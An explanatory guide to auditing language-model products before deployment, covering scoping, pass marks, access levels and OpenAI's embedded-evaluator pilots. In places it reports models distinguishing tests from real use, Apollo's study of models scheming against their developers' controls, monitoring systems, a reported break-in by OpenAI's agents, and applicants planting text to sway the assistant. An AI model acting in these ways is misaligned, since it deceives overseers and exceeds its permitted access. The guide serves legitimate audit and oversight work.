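# Auditing a large language model before deployment: testing its outputs, tracing their causes and reporting to clients and regulators

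## What a pre-deployment audit is and who relies on it

A pre-deployment audit of a large language model is an independent examination of the model, or a product that runs on it, before customers start to use it. The auditor tests the system against criteria agreed beforehand, records the evidence, and reports to the people deciding whether to release the product, buy it, insure it or permit it. Accountants have long done something similar with company books, but the practice is new for language models. Consistent ways of evaluating these systems "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call by the US standards agency for comments on draft guidance, open until March 2026.

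### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that predicts text. The user types a prompt, and the program splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights) then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A 300-word answer takes several hundred rounds.

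Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through the phrase "So long and thanks for" with a vocabulary of only four words. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{all}) = \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2}+e^{0.9}+e^{0.1}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.44$$

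The same sum gives 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The program then draws a word at random with those probabilities. "All" is the most likely word, but the program draws a different one more than half the time.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the program favors the words with the highest scores. The program divides each score by the temperature before applying the formula. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are almost equally likely. A developer can also make the program always take the top word, which gives the same output for the same prompt. But the text becomes generic and repetitive, and Jurafsky and Martin note that people don't run large models this way in practice.

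A language model can answer the same question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, even if nothing has changed, so an auditor who tests a question only once can miss an error. For example, an assistant that misquotes an interest rate once in fifty answers has a 98% chance of passing a single test.

The weights come from training. The developer first trains the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the weights to reduce the errors. The developer then trains it on examples of instructions with good responses, and after that on pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. Developers can't look up what the model has learned because nobody writes its knowledge in by hand. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a network trained on enough sentences like "The professor said that he" may link professors with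 male pronouns only.

### From the model to the product

Customers rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

Take an invented lender that wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about loans and give applicants a first indication of whether they qualify. The lender rents a model from a developer and builds four things around it:

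- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the software places ahead of whatever the customer types;
- a retrieval step, which looks up passages in the lender's policy documents and pastes them into the prompt;
- tools, meaning other software that the model can call on, here a repayment calculator and the applicant's credit file;
- filters, which block certain inputs and outputs.

The customer does not see the system prompt, which can be long. Jurafsky and Martin count 1,700 words in the system prompt of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

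Any of these parts can cause a failure by itself. If the policy folder holds last year's rates, even an excellent model will quote them. The system under audit is therefore the exact model version together with its system prompt, retrieval sources, tools, filters and settings. If any of these changes, the old results describe a different system.

The word "feature" causes confusion because auditors and researchers can mean different things by it. An auditor who comes from credit or recruitment uses it for a piece of the input, such as an applicant's income or postcode, while a researcher who studies the insides of neural networks uses it for a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Bengio and colleagues use it in the researcher's sense, for patterns that a model learned in training without a programmer coding them. In an image model, for example, early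 layers may respond to edges and deeper layers to faces.

The lender could easily confuse input features with internal ones. If it deletes the postcode from every application, the input feature is gone, but an internal feature for "poor neighbourhood", if the network has one, may still become active because the applicant mentioned a street or a school. "The model does not use the postcode feature" would then be true of the input but misleading about the network.

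### What makes an examination an audit

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines auditing as a systematic process in which someone independent gathers and weighs evidence about a piece of software, a company or a procedure, and reports the results to the people concerned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes audits of the developers of the most capable models, adds that the auditor must be qualified and that the purpose is assurance, which means giving outsiders grounds to believe that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard. The audits it proposes include both evaluation, which it defines as any activity that measures or characterises a system, and verification, which it defines as checking whether one specific claim is true.

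An audit, in other words, has testing inside it, and this is probably why people confuse it with the tests.

A benchmark run is a test with fixed questions, which software usually scores. Mökander and colleagues describe one called TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions in 38 subject areas, including health and politics, and yields a percentage. They warn that a strong score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field. The invented lender could pick a high-scoring model and then find that it misstates early-repayment fees, which no question covered. An auditor may well run benchmarks, but somebody still has to decide which ones are relevant to this product and what score is good enough.

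In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system misbehave, and change their approach as they learn what works. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this with the fixed inputs of a benchmark, and notes that red-teaming is adversarial rather than representative of a population. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary borrowers will run into it. The two kinds of work differ enough that NAAIMES (2026), in guidance for evaluators hosted on the website of Singapore's AI safety institute, leaves red-teaming out of scope. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus among red-teamers on scope, structure or assessment criteria, and criticises testers who concentrate on the model and neglect the product around it. Without criteria, a red team produces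 a list of failures, but an auditor has to say which of them breach a pass mark.

Certification is a formal declaration that a product meets a published standard. Mökander and colleagues write that "auditing does not equal certification", because certification requires an existing standard and institutions that keep the process honest. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it can also end without one. For example, the lender's auditor might report that the assistant meets eight criteria and fails two, and that there is too little evidence to judge one more.

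Mökander and colleagues also distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a rule, from risk audits, in which the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works and what could go wrong. They argue that compliance audits alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance for language models, partly because standards had not yet emerged when they wrote, and partly because a single model ends up in many uses that no sector's rulebook covers. The first reason is now dated, but the second has held up better.

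### Who decides what

The *auditee* is the developer or deployer whose model, product or practices are being audited. It decides whether to release the model or product, repair it or hold it back. The *auditor* decides whether the evidence supports a conclusion on each criterion, and with how much confidence, which auditors express as an assurance level. The *client* is whoever commissions the audit or relies on it in business, and decides whether to buy, deploy, insure or invest, and on what terms. The *regulator* decides whether the law allows the product, and whether to demand more evidence or changes first.

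A firm can hold more than one of these roles. The invented lender is a client when it reads an audit of the developer's model. It is an auditee when a financial supervisor wants to know how its own assistant treats applicants. If the lender also pays for that audit, it is both client and auditee, and readers of the report have good reason to check how independent the auditor was.

Brundage and colleagues argue that clients have reason to rely on an auditor because most organisations lack the expertise to run their own tests, and because one shared assessment is cheaper than a hundred amateur ones. They also argue that if buyers can't see which developer is careful, the careful one bears higher costs while a careless rival makes the same claims for less. Some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because they can't price them, and audits could give them data. This is plausible, and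 other industries offer precedents, but several of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they are also arguing for their own services.

Regulators' powers are uneven. Mökander and colleagues note that New York City requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions, but the rules are looser for developers of the models. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a document pledging, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes these steps as voluntary and reports that no law yet requires third-party evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers but does not require it.

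### Three places to look

Many steps separate a developer's first training run from a lender's customer, so an auditor has to choose where to look. Mökander and colleagues proposed auditing the company, the model and the finished product. Auditors in software and systems engineering already examined companies and applications, and AI developers had begun to evaluate and red-team their models, though not always in a structured way. Mökander and colleagues added a structured, independent audit of the model and a procedure that joins all three audits.

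A *governance audit* examines the company that makes the model. Auditors review its management structures and quality controls, assemble a dated record of how it built the model (purpose, design choices, training data, tests), and identify who is responsible for what. They need access to documents, staff and the premises. Only a governance audit can find problems that don't show up in the model's answers, such as a safety team without the authority to delay a launch, or a risky project that the company does not want to discuss publicly.

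A *model audit* examines the trained model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. Mökander and colleagues suggest that auditors test at least its performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, information security and truthfulness, and also review the training data. This audit can catch faults that every product built on the model will inherit. Attackers have extracted names and social security numbers that a model had memorised from its training text. An auditor with both the model and its training text can measure how much the model has memorised, but a lender who rents the model has neither.

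An *application audit* examines the finished product. Auditors first check whether its purpose is legal and within the developer's intended uses. If the purpose is illegal, the model's quality doesn't matter. They then check how the product's outputs affect different groups of people. Auditors assess discrimination mainly in this type of audit because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and jurisdiction, which aren't defined until the model has a particular use. They often need access only to the product's inputs and outputs.

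Each layer of auditing could uncover a different part of the problem if the invented assistant steered applicants from one district towards more expensive loans. An application audit would expose the steering. A model audit could help establish whether the model already had this tendency before the lender added anything. A governance audit might reveal that the developer's own testers had noticed it and that nobody was responsible for warning customers.

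The layers depend on each other. The application auditor uses the model auditor's list of known limitations to check that the lender designed around them. Logs from the product go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer has a process for using them. The layers also overlap. Training data, for example, falls under both the governance audit, which covers how the company gathered it, and the model audit, which covers the biases it contains.

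Mökander and colleagues argue for auditing models as well as their applications, because some risks are easier to manage upstream and developers are responsible for the stages they control. They call it a false dichotomy to say that auditors should examine only applications because harm happens there. Brundage and colleagues go further, arguing that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the frontier model it uses. This standard is demanding for a lender that cannot make its model supplier submit to an audit.

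The scheme's proposers acknowledge that they leave open who should carry out the audits, and they doubt whether existing metrics for qualities such as truthfulness measure those qualities. Brundage and colleagues have since widened the organisational side to include computing hardware and models that a company uses only internally. They also warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole.

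### Why audit before release, and why the result expires

If a fault in the lender's assistant is found before release, it can be fixed by correcting a document or rewriting the system prompt, or at worst by another round of training at the developer. If it is found after release, the lender has already turned people away and has to find them, reopen their cases and explain itself, possibly in court. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the pre-release stage to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before the developer decides whether to release. Brundage and colleagues offer some evidence that this works, citing government testers in Britain and the United States who found safety issues that developers then dealt with before launch. Those cases can't show how many faults the testing misses.

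An audit result can become outdated when the developer updates the model, the lender edits the system prompt, or customers start asking things nobody planned for. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit can mislead within days or weeks. Even a fresh result may make the system look better than it is, because models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues list this among the reasons reliable pre-deployment testing has become harder. Mökander and colleagues therefore want monitoring to continue after launch.

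The auditor first settles the scope, the pass marks and the terms of access. The auditor then tests the system's outputs, searches for behaviour that nobody listed in advance, and traces suspicious answers back to the input, the model's internals or its training data. Next, the auditor attacks the system, the auditee makes repairs, and the system is retested. Finally, the auditor reports the findings, and clients and regulators make their decisions.

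## Setting the scope: the system, the claims and the pass marks

The scope of an audit is a written agreement on what the auditor will examine, which claims the evidence has to support and what result is good enough. It comes first because a test result holds mainly for the conditions of the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings tested. An auditor who picks the wrong settings can work carefully and still get results that are irrelevant to the claims.

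The invented lender's assistant, which runs on a vendor's model, has two jobs. It answers borrowers' questions on the website, where the lender expects 200,000 conversations a month. It also drafts a note about each applicant for the loan officer who makes the decision, recommending "refer" (pass the application on for a full assessment) or "do not refer".

### Recording the system and its uses

The auditor first records the exact system in enough detail that someone else could rebuild it: the model version, the full text of the system prompt, the dates of the policy documents, the permissions of each tool, the filter thresholds and the temperature. Many companies would struggle to do this. ENSafrica's *Can Your AI Survive An Audit?* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that employees use public AI tools on their own initiative and that ordinary office software increasingly contains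 AI features, so a company may run far more AI systems than it has recorded. The law firm recommends keeping a register of each system's provider, intended use and risks, the information it processes, where that information goes and who is responsible. The lender can fill in most of this itself, but it may depend on the vendor to learn when the underlying model changes, and its contract may not require the vendor to tell it.

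Next the auditor lists who will use the system, for what, and how they might misuse it. The assistant's obvious users are borrowers and loan officers, but a broker might also paste in ten clients' applications at once, and a borrower in arrears might ask whether to pay the lender or the landlord first. Foreseeable misuses include typing in another customer's reference number, or writing "already approved by head office" in the box for employment details to try to get a better note. No such list is complete, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US non-profit, acknowledges in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings.

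One way to set the scope is to write down the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. Trail of Bits (2023), a security company, proposes borrowing the term "operational design domain" from automotive engineering, where it means the conditions in which a driving system is designed to behave properly. The domain for the lender's assistant might be questions in English about the lender's own personal loans. Writing this down is not enough, because worried borrowers will ask about other things too. When they do, the assistant should hand them over to a person, and the auditor can test whether it does.

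### Listing the harms

The list of harms should start out long. CDT's guide to auditing (2025) arranges inquiries into AI systems from broadest to narrowest: exploratory, structured, focused and specific. An exploratory inquiry starts from known risks and looks for others. An auditor who starts with a specific inquiry, with a test already chosen, will find only the harms that test can detect.

Brundage and colleagues propose four categories of risk for audits of frontier developers, and a lender can use them as prompts.

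*Intentional misuse* means using the system to do harm, for example to commit fraud, attack computers, spread disinformation or develop weapons. At the lender, a fraudster might question the assistant until he knows which invented job histories get a "refer" note.

*Unintended system behaviour* is behaviour that neither the developer nor the user wanted. The cause may be poor ability, weak safeguards or a system that pursues the wrong goal. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a system that permanently deletes critical files. The lender's typical case would be more routine, such as a wrong early-repayment fee.

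*Information security* covers theft and tampering. An intruder might copy a developer's model weights or a lender's customer data, or sabotage the system itself.

*Emergent social phenomena* are harms that arise from people's interactions with AI systems and aren't clearly misuse or malfunction, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or facilitation of self-harm. This category is relevant to consumer credit because people in serious debt are often in distress, and some of them will tell the assistant so.

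Brundage and colleagues checked their list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public log of failures. The list covered every incident except those that involved no frontier AI system, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that caused no very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. That coverage is good for their purpose, but the second exception should worry a lender, because its most likely failure harms each borrower slightly and happens thousands of times. They also deliberately leave out structural risks, including the loss of skills among people who rely on AI. If loan officers stopped reading applications and read only the draft notes, nothing in the four categories would lead the auditor to check for it.

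Discrimination has no separate category either. The lender would have to file it under unintended behaviour, where it is easy to overlook. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could miss the most consequential ways risk arises, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), CDT also observed that most industry proposals focus on catastrophes and so could overlook harm to civil rights and liberties. An auditor who copied such a scope might test whether the loan assistant helps with bioweapons but never check whether applicants from one district get worse notes.

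Who draws up the list also matters. CDT says one advantage of outside assessment is a wider range of perspectives and expertise. In a talk summarised in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, called for lawyers and auditors to work alongside AI specialists. Engineers can measure how often the assistant misquotes a fee, but a debt adviser is more likely to know which misquoted fee makes someone miss a payment, and a discrimination lawyer is more likely to know which harmless-looking facts act as proxies for ethnicity. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) makes this breadth a design requirement for assessments, which should cover process as well as outcomes, every stage of the system, and the people the system concerns.

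### Turning claims into criteria

The auditor then collects the claims that the auditee makes about the system in its advertising, contracts, technical documents and board presentations. Trail of Bits argues that auditors should measure a system against verifiable claims about what it is supposed to do, because they can't judge from narrow benchmarks whether it is fit for its setting.

Most claims have to be made more specific before anyone can verify them. Suppose the lender advertises an assistant that is "accurate and fair". Nonnecke (2024), in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming*, notes that NIST has identified over 50 types of bias, and that correcting one may bring out another, so an auditor has to state which types the audit examined. For the lender, "fair" might become "changing only the applicant's postcode does not change the recommendation". An auditor can test that with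 counterfactual pairs, which are two applications identical except for one fact. The report should make clear that this claim is much narrower than the advertised one.

Some claims can be tested but don't address what the system is supposed to do. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs instead of medical need. Hospitals and insurers had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A measure closer to need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An audit of how well the algorithm predicted costs could have found no problem. The lender's auditor should therefore ask what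 a "refer" note is meant to predict. If it is meant to predict profit but the advertisement promises to find affordable loans, testing its accuracy won't fix the mismatch.

Each criterion needs a test and a pass mark. For wrong statements of loan terms, the invented lender and its auditor agree that the upper 95% bound on the error rate must be below 2%. That bound is roughly the highest error rate that the test results leave plausible, so a lucky run on a few questions isn't enough to pass. If 2% of conversations contained a wrong statement, 4,000 borrowers' conversations a month would be affected, and somebody at the lender has to be willing to defend that number. Trail of Bits would have legislatures and regulators set tolerable levels of risk, since these depend on what society accepts. Where no rule sets a figure, the lender has to choose one and justify it in writing, perhaps by comparing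 the assistant with its telephone staff.

Before grading starts, the lender and auditor also have to agree on what counts as a wrong answer. A misquoted interest rate clearly does, but they need to decide whether an answer that states a fee correctly and omits an important exception does too. Otherwise, whoever grades the answers will in effect choose the pass mark.

Below the pass mark, the scope document should state the assumptions that make the test meaningful. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists several that AI evaluations commonly rely on, including that the evaluators have thought of all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones, and that the testers tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Many of these assumptions are currently hard to justify, and the paper proposes that regulators halt AI development when a developer can't justify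 them adequately. That would be drastic for a loan assistant, but the lender should at least record that its test questions resemble what borrowers will ask, and how it knows this.

Finally, each criterion needs a decision that depends on it and a named person to make that decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that New York City's law on audits of automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, made companies publish the results but did not make them stop using a biased tool. It could identify only around 20 employers that had published an audit. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of the audits, which give statistics on how people of different sexes and racial groups fare. CDT considers the law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for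 employers* (2026) predicts stricter enforcement, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Fines may lead to more audits, but they don't require employers to act on a bad result.

The main entries in the lender's scope look like this.

| Item | Entry (invented case) |
|---|---|
| System | One version of the vendor's model, with the lender's system prompt, policy documents, repayment calculator, credit-file access, filters and settings on a stated date |
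| Users and uses | Borrowers ask about loans (200,000 conversations a month); loan officers read draft "refer" or "do not refer" notes |
| Foreseeable misuse | Seeking another customer's file; planting text to obtain a better note |
| Claim | The assistant states loan terms correctly |
| Test | Realistic questions about rates, fees and deadlines, graded against the policy documents in force |
| Pass mark | Wrong statements of loan terms: upper 95% bound below 2% |
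| Decision | The head of lending opens the assistant to borrowers, or holds it back for repair and a retest |
| Excluded | The vendor's other models and internal security; loan officers' final decisions |

The last row excludes the officers' decisions, which keeps the audit affordable but assumes that officers review the notes. ENSafrica suggests asking who conducts the review, whether anyone records it and whether the reviewer can reject the output. If the lender can't answer, the auditor should bring the officers' decisions back into scope.

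Readers also need to see what an audit excluded beside its result. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, from a US government agency, says that disclosing scope and method is critical to comparing audits and believing them. A critic interviewed in Quartz's *While the law aims for transparency* said that HireVue, a video-interview company, announced that auditors had found no bias risks in its products. By his account, the auditors had reported only that they lacked the information to decide.

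### Four abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything in the scope and still make an abstraction error. Brundage and colleagues warn of four forms at frontier developers, and all four could also happen at the lender.

*Portfolio blindness* means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and assuming it represents the rest. Developers keep many versions of their models, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Suppose the lender's branch staff use a second assistant that can also change repayment dates. An audit of the website assistant could be accurate and still leave the board unaware of the riskier branch assistant.

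*Configuration drift* is a change in a system's settings after an audit that leaves the audit result no longer describing the product. Adding a tool or loosening a filter is enough to cause it. If the lender starts sending night-time conversations to a cheaper model a month after the audit, borrowers who write at night are using an untested system.

*Non-compositional safety* is the paper's term for parts that are safe separately but unsafe when combined. The lender's credit-file tool returns the file for any reference number it receives, which is acceptable while only authorised officers use it. The vendor's model passes its privacy tests because it holds none of the lender's files. Once the lender connects the model to the tool, a borrower who types a neighbour's reference number may receive the neighbour's file. Testing the parts separately can also overstate the risk, since strong controls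 around a model with worrying tendencies may keep the whole product low-risk.

*Boundary mismatch* means that a company protects one way into its system well and another badly. Thieves have taken AI research from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues, and anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the public product's protections. The lender might have a secure login page but keep the transcripts of all its conversations in a folder that any contractor can open.

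Brundage and colleagues conclude that the most important level of analysis for auditors is the company as a whole, though they expect products further down the supply chain to need their own assessments. But Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several interacting agents, adds many more sources of variance. "It's a mess," she said. The lender's auditor can't inspect the whole vendor either, so they should probably test the assembled product as borrowers will encounter it and list what the audit assumed without checking.

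### How scoping goes wrong

The auditor should have both sides sign and date the pass marks before testing. If the lender's test gives an upper bound of 2.6% shortly before launch, someone may suggest that 3% was always the more realistic pass mark. The argument may be reasonable, but the new mark would be based on the result it is supposed to judge, and it could be moved again after the next disappointing result. Some changes are legitimate, such as when the answer key turns out to contain last year's fees. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as problems emerge. If a criterion changes, the report should give the old and new versions, the reason for the change and the result under each.

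Criteria chosen by the auditee can cause problems before testing begins. Chowdhury criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results. The lender could do this without saying anything false, by proposing to test only fixed-rate loans, whose terms are simple, and leaving out the variable-rate loans that confuse many borrowers. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define metrics and criteria, and should protect them against gaming. The auditee still has to be involved, because it knows the product and can point out a badly framed question, but the auditor should have the final say and keep the actual test questions private.

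The test configuration can also differ from the product from the start, before any drift. Engineers often prepare a separate copy of a system for testing, and it tends to be tidier. The lender's test copy might have a freshly cleaned policy folder, a lower temperature and no connection to live credit files. The auditor can check for such differences by comparing the recorded settings line by line with those of the version awaiting release, then putting a sample of the test questions through the website as a borrower would. If the error rates differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor has to find the difference in set-up and rerun the affected tests before drawing conclusions about the product.

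## Agreeing access, independence and safe test conditions

Once both sides have signed the scope, they negotiate what the auditor may see, who pays, who controls the report and how to keep the tests from harming outsiders. Careful testing can't make up for bad terms. For example, if the lender's contract gives the auditor no right to see the assistant's logs, the auditor can count wrong answers but may never find out what caused them.

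### What each kind of access can answer

With black-box access, the auditor can only type inputs and read outputs. This is enough to count how often the lender's assistant misstates a fee, or to check whether a different postcode changes the "refer" note. It is much less useful for explaining a failure. When the assistant quotes the wrong early-repayment fee, the auditor can't tell whether the policy folder held an old document, the retrieval step picked the wrong passage or the model misread the right one. The auditor also can't rule out a failure that appears only after an untested phrase.

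Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the retrieved passages, the filter logs, the probability of each token, or the chain of thought (the working text that many models write before an answer). Token probabilities can save many queries. Suppose the model assigns a 3% probability to a wrong final digit in an interest rate. An auditor can learn this from one query if the probabilities are visible, but with only the answers would need 99 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, because $0.97^{99} \approx 0.05$. The chain of thought needs more caution, since a model's account of its reasoning may not match what the network computed.

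With white-box access, the auditor can inspect all of the model's weights and internal activity. The lender's auditor could then look for an internal feature for "poor neighbourhood", use the weights to calculate attacks instead of guessing at them, or retrain a copy to see how easily that removes its safeguards. (The section after next covers how much these tools add in measured trials.) But the auditor can't learn from the weights why the developer trained the model as it did, or whether somebody there ignored a warning.

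Answering those questions requires access to documents and staff. For example, John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that only training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to shutdown. If it did, the good score means little. Staff can also point out problems that aren't in any document. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "tell you what you're missing". Auditors still need to check what staff say against tests, because a manager may sincerely believe that officers review every draft note when they don't.

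The invented lender can give its auditor access to its system prompt, policy documents, filters and logs, but not to the model's weights, because it rents the model and has never seen them. The auditor can therefore trace a wrong fee to an outdated document. If the document was right and the model still stated the wrong fee, the auditor can show that the error happened but probably not why.

### The case for deeper access, and the developers' reply

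Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, when outside audits of leading models relied mainly on queries. They argued that white-box access allows stronger attacks, more thorough interpretation and further training of the model, and that information about its development helps auditors design more targeted tests. An auditor with only black-box access who finds no problems may have missed a prompt that would reveal one. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to disclose their level of access, since readers need to know it to interpret the results.

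The argument is strongest for rare or hidden faults. It is weaker for the lender's main criterion, the rate of wrong loan terms in ordinary conversations, because an auditor can estimate that rate well from outside by asking the model enough realistic questions.

Developers reply that their weights and training methods are trade secrets, and that giving more people or machines access to them increases the risk of theft. This is a stronger argument against sending weights off-site than against letting auditors in. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of these details should stay confidential, and propose showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They note that companies already share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. They also suggest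 that an AI program could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditor would then have to trust the summary and whoever set up the program.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. When an auditor queries a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can normally read the questions and could train the next version to answer them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) covers a pilot that addresses this. Google DeepMind staff write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and they expect the guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The lender's auditor may have to settle for a promise in the contract that neither the lender nor the vendor will read, keep or train on the test questions.

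### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers this difference. The level is higher when the auditor verifies more and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Access and methods | What the auditor can speak to | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
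| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes; the best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes few assumptions for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet, technically or organisationally |
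| AAL-4 | Deep enough to check for deception by the company | Can rule out materially significant deception | Not yet, technically or organisationally |

Access at any level could include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope.

Auditors also need time to use their access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from the evaluation non-profit METR and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". An audit report should therefore state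 how long the auditors had and whether people or AI agents read the evidence.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

TecnoAndroid notes that, until recently, AI companies brought in outside reviewers only shortly before a model's public launch. The July breach increased the pressure to let them in earlier. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic pledged to have independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic had the idea first, but according to TecnoAndroid, OpenAI seems to have been the first to act on it. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

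Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against the people who control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will ask whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists what the team may see: relevant code and datasets, results of training runs, and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible or would compromise security or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

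Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask for redactions on similar terms. Mowshowitz quotes a stricter rule for what Apollo learns from conversations with employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers might not know what was left out.

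METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a program rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It may sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which will cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

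Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff may query a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may also read raw chains of thought, selected evaluations, many transcripts and safety documents. They can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It has editorial control over the report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report.

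Goodfire will use its tools for analysing models' internals to monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some of what it learns, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire's part is closer to consulting, because an audit has to report to outsiders who rely on it.

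Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Von Arx said that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the July breach before the company fired him, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Nightingale researchers had warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

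OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, its head of frontier assurances, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

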